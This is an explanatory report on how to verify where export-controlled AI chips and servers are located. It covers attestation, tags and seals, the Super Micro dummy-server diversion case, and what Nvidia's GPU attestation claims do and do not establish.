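# Proving where a hardware device is located, not only that it is genuine

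## Four separate claims about a device: identity, condition, location and contents

Location verification means establishing where a physical device is without relying on the word of whoever holds it. Authentication establishes that a device is genuine, but not where it is, because a processor can be moved to any building with power and cooling and still have the same serial number and pass the same authentication checks.

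Most current interest in the subject comes from the trade in AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers those controls, had no reliable way to know where a chip went after its first export, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress explained in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The same article reported an estimate that smugglers took 100,000 controlled chips into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to one million that is so wide because the chips' locations are unknown.

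Other people need the same kind of proof. Some cloud customers must keep data inside a particular country under data-residency rules, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a check on chip location could help them confirm compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long monitored nuclear material through cameras in tamper-evident housings, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) treats as a precedent for chips. Governments that agreed to limit AI development would want to know where each other's chips were, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes chip location tracking among its tools for verifying such an agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates location as critical for both a treaty and export control.

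### A server sold to Johor

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a manufacturer sells a server with eight AI accelerators (chips specialised for the arithmetic of AI models) to a Malaysian company. The US export licence names one data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Months later, an official hears that the server may be in Shenzhen, in southern China, some 2,600 km away. Export officials use the term "diversion" for moving a controlled device to a place or user that its licence does not allow.

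Johor is a plausible setting. It drew more than $25 billion of investment in about eighteen months as its data-centre industry grew, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'*, and Washington wanted guarantees that Nvidia's processors would go only into Malaysian data centres. The licence is also realistic, because Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires one for advanced AI chips bound for Malaysia. The rule exempts end users with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, but the Malaysian buyer has neither.

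The official starts with a file containing the server's serial number, a record of the sale, and the address the buyer declared. All three entries date from delivery or earlier, so none is an observation of the machine today. The official's suspicion combines four claims that need separate evidence.

| Claim | Question about the server | What the file contains | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
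| Identity | Which unit is this? | The serial number | Whether the machine that answers a check is the one that the maker sold |
| Condition | Has anyone altered it? | Nothing after the sale | Whether someone has opened it, removed accelerators or replaced its built-in software |
| Location | Where is it now? | The declared address | Whether the server is still there, or ever arrived |
| Contents | What does it hold or run? | Nothing | Which programs and data are on it |

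Authenticity belongs to the first row. A device is authentic if the stated manufacturer made it and it is the individual unit it claims to be. Provenance is the history of where an object came from and who has held it. An AI chip can pass from its designer to a server builder, then to a distributor, a reseller and a customer. Avellar and Grunewald describe the resellers as a diffuse network of small firms around the world. A provenance record is reliable only up to its last honest entry, and even a complete record shows only where the device has been.

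A case from November 2026 shows that good records of the other kinds are little evidence of location. Bloomberg reported that a rack holding 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips was in a data centre in Shanghai. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reported that Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, traced the serial numbers to its shipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 and said it did not know how the equipment had got to China. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reported that Gigabyte also said it had obtained every export permit and a signed agreement against diversion. If all this is right, Gigabyte's records were accurate but did not show that the rack had been moved to China.

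The accusation about Shanghai calls for the same caution as the sale record because it also relies on paperwork. Bloomberg identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Malaysia's trade ministry faced a similar problem that month with a local subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies wrongdoing. *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the ministry was working with customs to find out whether any of the chips that had entered the country had since left it.

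Contents matter even if the Johor server never moved, because a server at the right address can still be part of a violation. The November rule also covers computing power that customers use remotely. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence for chips that it knows will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or certain other places. Total processing performance is a BIS measure of chip speed. One eight-accelerator server is far below the 12 million threshold, but the rule counts capacity across a whole data centre and across linked ones. It can also reach chips already in place if their use changes.

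Malaysian regulations do not require data centres to reveal their end users, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat the end user as something to verify separately from location and use. A technical check on the server can at best establish which programs and data are on it, so corporate records are needed to establish who owns the company that rents it.

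### What a signed reply contains

The verifier is the party that wants assurance about a device, here the export official or someone who works for one. The prover is the device, or its holder, that must supply that assurance. *RFC 9334*, a reference design from the internet standards body IETF, calls the prover the "attester" and adds a "relying party", which acts on the verifier's findings. This role matters for chips because an exporter or an outside auditor might run the check and BIS might act on the result. BIS would then have to trust the exporter or auditor as well as the device.

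Remote checks usually depend on a digital signature. The device holds a secret key, which is a long number, and uses it to compute a signature from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the message since. The verifier also needs evidence that the public key belongs to a real device of that make, normally a certificate signed by the manufacturer.

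If the device only signed its answer, its holder could record one good answer and replay it for years. To prevent this, the verifier first sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and the device signs it together with the answer, so an old recording will contain the wrong number. *RFC 9711* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues), a proposed internet standard for such answers, requires a nonce to have at least 64 bits of randomness, or about 18 billion billion possible values.

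The same standard has separate fields for each of the four claims. The identity field holds a permanent number that no other product may share. One condition field records whether the device started up with software its manufacturer authorised, and another shows the state of its debugging facilities, which an engineer or an intruder could use to read its memory. The contents fields list the installed software and hold measurements, typically short digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters the program. The location field holds a latitude and longitude that the device reports about itself, which may be minutes or hours old.

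A single signature can cover all of these fields, so evidence for one claim can be mistaken for evidence of another. The signature shows that the device's key signed the coordinates, but their accuracy depends on the source of the position. GPS is a poor source because attackers can fake it and the signal often can't get through a data centre's walls. A genuine, unaltered server could therefore sign a false position even if its cryptography worked correctly. It could also omit the location and still produce a valid answer, because the standard makes every field optional.

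Remote attestation is a signed statement that a device makes about its identity and software, which a verifier checks from afar. In practice, the attestations made by protected processors in data centres leave out location. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that the attestation reports of Intel's and AMD's server processors certify that the chip is genuine and what state its software is in, but contain nothing about where the machine is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) makes the same point about Nvidia's attestation. An official who received a flawless attestation from the Johor server would have good evidence about its identity and some of its software, but still would not know which country it was in.

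### The exchange test

Most of these confusions can be caught by asking whether someone could replace one of the two things a check supposedly links and still pass the check. If so, the check does not link them. A binding is a check that fails whenever either thing is replaced.

The file on a server lists a serial number and a declared address. A sticker is supposed to link the serial number to the server, but stickers come off, and US prosecutors allege that smugglers of Super Micro servers put serial-number stickers on dummy machines to deceive inspectors. The declared address is supposed to show that the server is in Johor, but the file would list the same address if the server were in Shenzhen.

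Signed replies give stronger evidence for some links. If someone substitutes last month's reply for today's, the nonce won't match, so the check binds the reply to the request. Attestation can also bind a program to a machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the protection that AMD builds into its server processors, lists three attacks that are possible without attestation: running the customer's program unencrypted while claiming otherwise, modifying the code before loading it, or running a different program and pretending it is the real one. With attestation, the hardware signs a measurement of what was present at loading, and a different program gives a different measurement. But every signature still verifies if the machine is moved to another building.

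A verifier could send the server a hard calculation and check the answer, but a different chip could have computed the correct result. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* notes that existing checks of this type explicitly leave open which physical chip did the work.

A verifier can be misled even when the identity and location checks both pass. Suppose the Johor server is actually in Shenzhen and signs a fresh nonce correctly, while a cheap computer in the Johor data centre answers a separate message so quickly that it must be nearby. The verifier has good evidence of a genuine server and good evidence of a machine in Johor, and may wrongly conclude that the genuine server is in Johor. Nothing ties the quick answer to the server, because any other machine in the building could have given it. Rezabek and colleagues describe a related attack in cloud computing, in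 which an operator combines valid attestations from different machines so that they appear to come from one. Adding more checks does not solve the problem unless at least one of them ties the others to the same machine.

### Three kinds of holder

Whether someone could make an exchange depends on who has the device, and what they would spend.

A cooperative holder wants the verifier to reach the true answer. An example is a cloud company that keeps its customers' data in Malaysia and wants to show it. Mistakes can still happen, as when a technician moves a server and forgets to update the inventory, or a repair puts a different accelerator under an old label. The verifier's task is to catch these mistakes, and a signed statement that includes a location may be enough. Rezabek and colleagues make a similar assumption when they trust large cloud providers to guard their own buildings, reasoning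 that a provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking a customer's machine.

A lying holder gives false information but does not tamper with the hardware. They can forge papers, set up a shell company, move the server by air, and reroute or delay the messages between it and the verifier. *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips, declared as electric components, at the country's main airport. A verifier can put very little trust in the address a lying holder declares, but can still rely on a secret key inside the chip, because the holder cannot extract it by lying.

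The hardest opponent to defend against has full physical possession of the device and money to spend. Such an opponent can open the server, attach equipment to the wiring between processor and memory, and try to extract the chip's secret key. Any computer with that key can sign as the chip from anywhere, so a signature no longer proves that the chip made it. Rezabek and colleagues cite attacks on the memory wiring that cost under $1,000, and physical attacks have already extracted attestation keys from Intel processors. Intel and AMD both state that their protections do not cover this kind of active tampering.

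That price does not apply directly to the accelerators. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip, where it is very small and difficult to remove. According to the article, removing it would take highly specialised tools. The cost of such an attack is uncertain, but the shipment at the Malaysian airport gives some idea of what a smuggler could afford. Customs valued it at about $12.2 million, or roughly $400,000 per server. An obstacle that costs $1,000 to overcome will not protect a server worth that much, but a key that takes weeks of laboratory work to extract might, particularly since the Johor server contains eight accelerators, each with its own key.

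## Tags and seals: proving a marking has stayed on its object

A tag is a marking or small component that identifies the object carrying it, such as the serial-number sticker on the Johor server. Inspectors need tags because servers of the same model look alike. An inspector looks up the number in a record and concludes that the machine in the room is the one in the record.

A tag identifies a machine only if it is still on the machine it was first attached to. Someone who carefully peels a sticker off one server and presses it onto another leaves the number and hologram intact, so a scanner will still accept it. The scan confirms that the sticker is genuine, but not that it is on the right server. Better cryptography doesn't solve this problem. A radio tag with a secret key that nobody can copy may still answer every challenge correctly after it is removed from the server, but its answers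 then identify only the tag.

A seal is a device that shows afterwards whether someone opened a container or removed a tag. Unlike a lock, it does not keep anyone out. Some products are both tag and seal, such as a label that tears when someone peels it. An intact seal on a crate is evidence that nobody has opened the crate since the seal went on, but it is not evidence of what the packer put inside. Unless someone independent looked inside just before the sealing, the crate could have held scrap metal from the start.

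### Dummy servers in a warehouse

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China. Prosecutors did not name the servers' manufacturer, but Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, confirmed its connection with the three in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) and noted that it was not a defendant.

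The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) that two of the defendants directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for the company's own use. The two defendants were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office. The servers allegedly went to Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China.

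The defendants allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas, in Company-1's warehouses, where anyone checking would have expected to find the real ones. Super Micro's compliance staff audited the stock in August 2025. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, dates a separate inspection by the US Commerce Department, which includes BIS, to December. Before that inspection, the third defendant, a broker named Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, and another broker allegedly unboxed some of the dummies used in August, removed and attached labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, and repacked the dummies in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work.

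Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court by then. Sun's plea does not prove the case against the other two defendants, or every detail of the indictment.

News reports on the case cite two sums. About $2.5 billion is the value of all the servers that Company-1 bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. About $510 million is the value of the US-assembled servers that allegedly went to China in the few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. The $510 million is a minimum for that period, and it is the only diverted amount that the U.S. Attorney's Office put a figure on. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, reported for CNN that the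 three faced charges of diverting the full $2.5 billion. Prosecutors may believe that nearly all of those servers went to China, but their press release gives no total.

The number of machines is uncertain too. A parallel Department of Justice press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, quotes an FBI official referring to "hundreds of servers". At about $400,000 each, as in the Malaysian airport seizure, $510 million would buy nearly 1,300 servers and $2.5 billion more than 6,000. Those estimates fit better with the thousands of dummies than with the official's figure.

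Accounts also differ on where the stickers came from. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis (2026), in *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer with helping smuggle billions*, reported for Reuters that the labels came off the real machines before they were sent to China. In their press releases, the prosecutors mention only that the two men took labels and stickers off the boxes and dummies and put labels and stickers on them. Some of the dummies had already been used in the August audit, so the stickers the men removed may have been left over from it. The ones they attached could have been genuine or forged.

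Forged stickers and moved stickers need different remedies. A label that nobody can copy would stop a forger, but not someone who warms the original until it peels off. In either case, an inspector comparing the stickers with a list of serial numbers would have found a match, so that check fails the exchange test.

An inspector could have exposed a dummy by trying to switch it on. But a warehouse full of boxed equipment is a poor place to run AI servers, and Company-1 had allegedly prepared an explanation for why they were there. The summary of the indictment describes false lease agreements suggesting that the company had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying, and says that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. No label could have made up for the auditor's absence on one occasion when, according to Scannell's report of the indictment, Sun photographed and filmed the staged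 servers for the auditor, who was elsewhere enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

### What a tag has to do

A good tag is hard to copy. A printed number makes a poor tag because anyone with a printer can reproduce it. Stronger tags use random physical detail, such as the way particles settle in glue, which even the tag's maker cannot repeat on purpose.

Removing the tag must destroy it or change it in a way that an inspector can measure. The usual approach is to make the tag from a fragile material that tears. Ruonan Han, an electrical engineer at MIT, had a radio tag made of fragile paper on his windscreen, put there by his car wash so that he could not lend his membership to another car. A solvent can dissolve the glue and free the paper undamaged, which led Han to look for something better, according to MIT News' *This tiny, tamper-proof ID tag can authenticate almost anything*.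 The paper that followed, *A Packageless Anti-Tampering Tag Utilizing Unclonable Sub-THz Wave Scattering* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024), adds that careful peeling can also get around fragile packaging and that a tamperer can sometimes repair the damage.

The position of the tag matters as much as its design. The US export controls apply to the Johor server because of its eight accelerators, but the serial-number sticker is on the case. Even a perfect tag on the lid would show only that the lid is original. Someone could take out all eight accelerators, ship them to Shenzhen in a suitcase and leave the lid behind. To detect this, the manufacturer would need to tag each accelerator or seal the case so that reaching them leaves a trace. Both options complicate repairs. Technicians have to open working servers to replace failed parts, so either they break seals for legitimate reasons or someone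 trustworthy has to be present at each repair.

Finally, the inspector needs a record made when the tag went on, by someone who knew that the object was real, because a torn or altered tag is informative only when compared with its original state. The record must also be inaccessible to anyone who might gain by changing it. Manufacturers are the natural keepers, since they attach the tags, but in the Super Micro case prosecutors allege that a co-founder and a sales manager were working against their own company's compliance team. In *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues list recognising and reducing the insider threat among practical ways to improve nuclear safeguards. The same threat is a reason to give someone outside the company a copy of each AI chip's record.

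### Designs compared by what they bind

The designs below differ mainly in how many of these requirements they meet. The last column applies the exchange test to each.

| Design | What the inspector compares | What the design binds | What someone could still exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial label | A number with a list | The number to the sticker | The whole server |
| Radio tag | A radio reply with a list of tags | The identity to the tag's chip | The whole server |
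| Random-particle tag | Reflections from particles with photographs taken at attachment | The coating to the surface under it | Parts elsewhere in the server |
| IAEA metal cap seal | Marks inside the cap with a record made before use | The cap and wire to a closed container | The contents before sealing, or later through another opening |
| MIT terahertz tag | Waves scattered in the glue with a reading taken at attachment | The tag's chip to the surface under it | Parts elsewhere in the server |

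A radio tag improves on a label because an inspector can read many tags quickly, and because a tag with its own key is difficult to forge. Its weakness is its attachment to the object. Lee and colleagues point out that someone can detach any radio tag from a genuine item and reattach it to a fake, even if nobody can clone the tag's identity.

Random-particle tags came from arms control, where inspectors wanted to recognise individual pieces of military equipment without learning how they worked. In the version that Sandia National Laboratories developed in the United States, a technician coats part of the surface with clear resin full of tiny reflective crystals. An inspector then photographs the patch with light from several directions. The crystals lie at different angles, so different ones shine in each photograph, and a flat printed copy of one photograph will not reproduce the rest.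 The resin also bonds the tag to the surface, so peeling it off disturbs the crystals and the tag cannot be moved intact.

The IAEA uses seals for a different purpose, to show that nobody has opened a container of nuclear material or interfered with the agency's equipment between visits. For decades the agency relied on a small metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire loop. An inspector threads the wire through the container's fastening, so nobody can open the container without cutting the wire or opening the cap. Before issuing a cap, agency staff record the random marks on its inside. At a later visit the inspector removes the cap and sends it to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the marks with the record.

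The agency therefore learns of a substitution only after the cap has travelled to Vienna, and the inspector has to fit a new one each time. Some newer IAEA seals use optical fibre instead of wire. With one type, the inspector photographs the pattern of light at the end of a bundle of fibres and compares it on the spot with a photograph taken at installation. Another type sends pulses of light around the loop and records when they stop arriving, so it shows when the seal was opened.

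Any of these seals could close a rack of servers, but they would only show whether the rack's door had been opened. An inspector would still need to identify the servers before closing it. In nuclear safeguards, the agency deals with this by measuring or counting the material separately. The equivalent for chips would be to have every accelerator prove its identity electronically, and then to seal the rack while the inspector watches.

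### Reading the glue

Lee, Chen, Han and their colleagues at MIT built a tag that uses the glued joint between the tag and the object as a fingerprint. The tag is a silicon chip of about 4 square millimetres, and the glue contains metal particles about 0.3 mm across. The randomly settled particles and the roughness of the object's surface form a pattern, which breaks when someone peels the tag off.

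An inspector holds a reader over the chip and sends in 263-gigahertz waves, far above the frequencies ordinary radio tags use. The chip directs part of the signal down through narrow slots into its silicon, and the wave scatters off the particles below. Other slots near the edges pick up some of the scattered wave and return it to the reader. The high frequency matters because waves reveal little about objects much smaller than their wavelength. At 263 gigahertz the wavelength is about 1.1 mm in air, but silicon shortens it by a factor of about 3.5, to roughly the diameter of a particle.

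One measurement would capture little of a three-dimensional pattern, so the chip switches between different sending slots, beam directions and receiving slots, which gives 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 paths through the glue. The fingerprint is the signal strength on each path across a range of frequencies. The vendor stores a reading when the tag goes on, and an inspector later compares a new reading with it.

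The two readings will never be identical, because of noise and small changes in the reader's position. The test is whether two readings of the same glue are closer together than readings of different glue. The MIT team treated each reading as a list of numbers and calculated the distance between lists. On average, readings from different samples were 3.6 times as far apart as repeated readings from the same sample. Averaging over three times as many measurements raised the ratio to 5.5. It should have risen to about 6 if repeated readings differed only because of noise, so noise probably caused most of the difference, and more averaging would help further.

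The team trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to make the final decision on whether two readings came from the same glue. It learned from 820 pairs of readings and then judged 153 new pairs with 99.34% accuracy, or one mistake. That test is too small to estimate the error rate precisely. Even if the pairs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from close to zero to about 3.6%, at 95% confidence. Lee told MIT News that the small sample was a drawback and that wide use would supply more data.

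The experiment's design is a bigger limitation than its sample size. The team mounted the chip on a circuit board with a hole in it and pressed the chip's underside against interchangeable 3D-printed pieces, each with its own patch of hardened silicone and iron powder. They did not glue tags to products, peel them off and stick them on again. The chip also ran on an external clock signal for these readings, not as a self-contained tag. The 99.34% figure therefore measures how well the system tells one patch of glue from another. It doesn't show whether a skilled person could remove the tag with the glue layer intact. Han was careful on this point, calling the responses impossible to duplicate "as long as the glue interface is destroyed by a counterfeiter."

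The paper also doesn't report how the pattern changes as the glue ages or warms up, which matters because an AI accelerator runs hot for years. A drifting pattern would cause false alarms, and loosening the match to allow for drift would make substitution easier. The tag reader also has to be within about 4 cm of the tag and tilted less than 10 degrees from it, so someone has to bring it close to every tagged part, in some cases by opening the server.

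### How seals fared against people trying to defeat them

The MIT tag has not yet faced a determined opponent, but many commercial seals have. Roger Johnston spent years testing them as head of the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, and later at Argonne National Laboratory. In this work, defeating a seal means getting past it and leaving it, or a replacement, in a state that passes the normal inspection. Just cutting a seal off doesn't count, because an inspector would notice.

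*Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) studied 94 seals. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) assessed another 198 and added new results for seals already reported on. The team later gave its total as 244 designs, fewer than the two counts combined, so some probably appear in both sets. The designs ranged from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones, and their prices differed by a factor of 10,000. About a fifth played some part in nuclear safeguards.

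Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that its team defeated every seal it examined, in times that ranged from three seconds to two hours and averaged four minutes. In most of the attacks, the team opened the seal, closed it again and repaired any damage. Most attackers worked alone with simple tools, which cost little compared with a $400,000 server.

More expensive seals took only slightly longer to defeat. On average, each extra dollar added less than one second. At that rate, spending an extra $100 per seal would delay an attacker by less than two minutes, and someone alone in a warehouse for a weekend has far longer than that. In *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* (2006), Johnston also wrote that manufacturers, vendors and users typically overestimate, often greatly, how hard their seals are to defeat. The label seals in that title are adhesive, like the stickers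 in the Super Micro case.

These results are about twenty years old or more, and they come from specialists whose job was to defeat seals. An ordinary smuggler might take longer or botch the attempt. But a smuggler who expects to move hundreds of servers can afford to buy a box of the same seals and practise, or to hire someone who already knows how. A seal released since the tests may be much better, but a buyer should want to see it withstand a similar test before relying on it.

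There is a good case that seals work when inspectors know what to look for and compare each seal with a record of how it looked when it was applied. The attacks mostly relied on repairing damage, and a repair only has to be good enough to pass the next inspection. An inspector who just glances to check that a seal is in place will miss a repaired scratch, but one who has seen examples of defeated seals and has a close-up photograph from the day of sealing is much more likely to spot it. Johnston (2003), in *How to be a Better Seal User*, blamed misconceptions, wishful thinking and poor practice for much of the trouble. He did not conclude that seals are useless, and his 2006 advice lists personnel and training among the factors that determine which seal is best for a job.

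The IAEA's procedure follows the same reasoning, because the close comparison takes place in a laboratory and does not depend on what a tired inspector notices in poor light. The method takes skilled staff time, which limits how many servers can be sampled and so how useful it is for a large fleet of chips. It also assumes that the inspector is honest and present. Training would not have helped with the auditor who was allegedly being entertained elsewhere, and a photograph taken by the holder shows only what the holder chose to put in front of the camera.

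For export control, the results support spending on records and inspections before more expensive seals. They also support using checks that a dummy cannot pass even with a convincing label, such as having the inspector choose some machines at random and watch them start up.

### An intact tag in another country

Suppose these problems are solved and every accelerator in the Johor server carries a tag that nobody can copy, move or repair. An inspector visits the data centre and finds that all eight tags match the factory's record. The official now has strong evidence that those accelerators were in Johor at that hour. The inspector used the tags to identify the accelerators, but knew their location from being in the building.

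If the holder ships the server to Shenzhen the next morning, the tags will still be intact and match the record, because nobody has separated them from the accelerators. Even a perfect tag shows only that it has stayed on its object, not where the object is. Gigabyte's serial numbers had the same limitation in the Shanghai case.

A seal can give better evidence of location if it joins the server to the building, for example with a sealed cable from the rack to an anchor in the floor. Anyone moving the rack would have to break or defeat the seal. But an inspector would discover the move only at the next visit, perhaps a year later, and wouldn't know where the server had gone. An official who wants to find out within hours needs a reply from the server itself over a network.

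## Remote attestation: getting a device to prove its identity and software

The official could avoid a trip to Johor if the server replied over a network and the holder couldn't fake the reply. Remote attestation is the usual way to prevent such fakes: the device signs its reply with a secret key that the holder doesn't have.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), a reference design by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines two roles besides the attester, verifier and relying party. An endorser vouches for the device, and a reference value provider publishes what its software should look like. The manufacturer usually fills both roles, so Nvidia would fill them if the Johor server's eight accelerators are its data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, chips first designed for drawing images and now widely used for AI).

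### One attestation, from the factory to the verdict

The procedure starts at manufacture, when each chip gets its own secret key. The manufacturer can generate the key on separate equipment and copy it in, or have the chip generate it. If the key is copied in, it exists outside the chip for a while, so the factory has to guard the equipment and the path from it to the chip. If the chip generates the key, the secret never leaves the chip, but the factory must still be sure that the public key it records came from that chip. Otherwise, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, an attacker could get the manufacturer to endorse a key the attacker controls.

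The manufacturer then signs a certificate for the chip's public key. A verifier stores Nvidia's root certificate, which it trusts, and follows a chain of signatures from there to the GPU's certificate, so it doesn't need to have each GPU's public key in advance.

Years later, the verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a number chosen for that request. By signing it, the GPU shows that it produced the report after the verifier chose the number, but not that it collected the information in the report then. A device may take measurements when it starts up, store them and sign them much later. Its condition can also change just after it signs. A new report can therefore contain old information, which matters most for information that nobody measures again, such as an address.

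The main measurements in the report are digests, or short fingerprints, of the software the GPU loaded. A program can't be trusted to measure itself, because an altered version could report the original's digest. Each layer of software therefore measures the next one before handing over control. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, permanent code in read-only memory measures the bootloader (the small program that starts everything else), and the bootloader measures the core of the operating system. Nothing measures the permanent code, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's claims about it.

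The GPU puts the nonce and the measurements into a report and signs it. The verifier checks the signature, then compares the measurements with reference values, the digests that unaltered software should produce. Nvidia publishes these values in separate files for the driver (the software that lets the rest of the server use the GPU) and the vBIOS (firmware stored on the GPU's board).

Certificates can also become untrustworthy after Nvidia issues them, for example if someone steals a key. The verifier therefore checks with an online service whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain. The service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown" and signs this response together with another nonce, so that nobody can replay a "good" response from before the theft.

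Finally, the verifier issues a verdict, and the relying party decides how to act on it. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to deliver the verdict. In the "passport model", the holder obtains a signed verdict and shows it to whoever asks. In the "background-check model", the relying party receives the device's report and forwards it to the verifier. The background check suits an export agency better, because a holder can show a passport issued before the server moved. An agency that accepts passports has to require a recent date.

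### What Nvidia's claims establish

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier reports after checking one of the company's GPUs. Version 3.0 contains six claims about the check as a whole, including an overall result of true or false, and 31 about the GPU. Despite the title, most of the claims are the verifier's findings about the GPU's report, and the GPU supplied only some of the underlying facts. The table groups the 31 GPU claims by purpose.

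| Group | Number of claims | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Report and certificate | 5 | A key that Nvidia certified, and has not revoked, signed the report |
| Freshness | 2 | The GPU made the report after the verifier chose the nonce |
| Reference values | 13 | The files of expected digests are genuine and match the installed versions |
| Software | 3 | The driver and vBIOS have known versions and the expected digests |
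| Identity | 4 | The GPU has a certain maker, model, chip family and individual number |
| Condition | 2 | Secure boot is on and debugging is off |
| Connections | 1 (optional) | The GPU has certain physical links to the switch chips that join GPUs |
| Issuer | 1 | A named party issued the claims |

Thirteen of the 31 claims concern the reference values, the expected digests that the verifier compares with the device's measurements. Someone who could replace a file of these values could make altered firmware pass, so the verifier checks each file's signature, certificates, format and version. It also checks that the driver and vBIOS files do not both supply an expected value for the same numbered measurement. A single claim records the result of the comparison as "success" or "fail".

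The official has to do more to check identity than the table suggests. Each GPU's individual number appears as a string of characters, but no claim compares it with a list of the GPUs that the Malaysian company bought, so any healthy Nvidia GPU could get an overall result of true. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an employer that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, not other sound laptops from the same manufacturer. A certificate from the manufacturer is not enough for that, so the employer needs its own list of devices or keys. For Johor, someone would have to record eight GPU numbers at the time of sale and give them to the official.

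The format of the individual number comes from the IETF standard *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (RFC 9711). The standard requires that the number never change but does not prescribe any defence against someone changing it. Because the standard only defines a message format, the IETF left the security of every claim to the manufacturer. How hard it is to alter an Nvidia GPU's number therefore depends on Nvidia's engineering.

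The debugging claim is also weaker than it might look. The IETF standard has five levels, from "enabled" to "disabled fully and permanently", but Nvidia's list uses only "enabled" and "disabled". In the standard, plain "disabled" means debugging is off now. Someone may have turned it on earlier, even since the GPU last started, and may be able to turn it on again. If Nvidia uses the word the same way, the claim covers only the moment it was made.

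The entry for the chip-family claim looks out of date. It describes a test for whether the GPU belongs to the Ampere or Hopper generation, both older than the Blackwell chips reported in Shanghai. Nvidia's software may already recognize newer chips, but an official checking one should confirm this before relying on the claim.

It also matters who runs the verifier. Nvidia offers a remote service and a software kit, and version 1.0 of the list has separate claims for a "local verifier" and a "remote verifier". A company checking its own machines can reasonably use the local one. An export official shouldn't accept a result from a verifier that the holder controls, because the holder could edit the program to return "true" every time. The official needs the GPU's signed report, or a verdict signed by someone independent of the holder. If Nvidia's remote service signs the verdict, the official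 relies on Nvidia for the certificate, the reference values and the verdict.

### No claim for location, owner or job

None of the claims in versions 1.0, 2.0 or 3.0 covers the GPU's location, owner or current job, so Nvidia's tracking programme, Fleet Intelligence, must get its location estimate from something else.

The claim closest to a location is the optional one about links to NVSwitches, the chips that carry data between GPUs. It could help show which GPUs share a set of switches, and those GPUs must be physically close together. If an inspector had seen one of them in Johor that day, the others would probably be there too. But a smuggler could move all eight GPUs and their switches together without breaking any of the links.

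Two claims in the IETF standard could supply indirect evidence of whether a device has moved, although Nvidia's list includes neither. One gives the number of seconds since the device last started, and the other counts how many times it has started. A server normally loses power when someone removes it from a rack and ships it. If an inspector saw a server on Monday and it could prove on Friday that it had been running continuously since then, it would be unlikely to have been shipped elsewhere. A restart would not show that the server had moved, because servers restart for many innocent reasons.

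A change of ownership is harder for a chip to detect, because a sale need not change anything inside it. The IETF standard allows for a semi-permanent identifier that a device can replace when it changes hands, but someone has to trigger the replacement, and a seller who is hiding the sale has no reason to do so.

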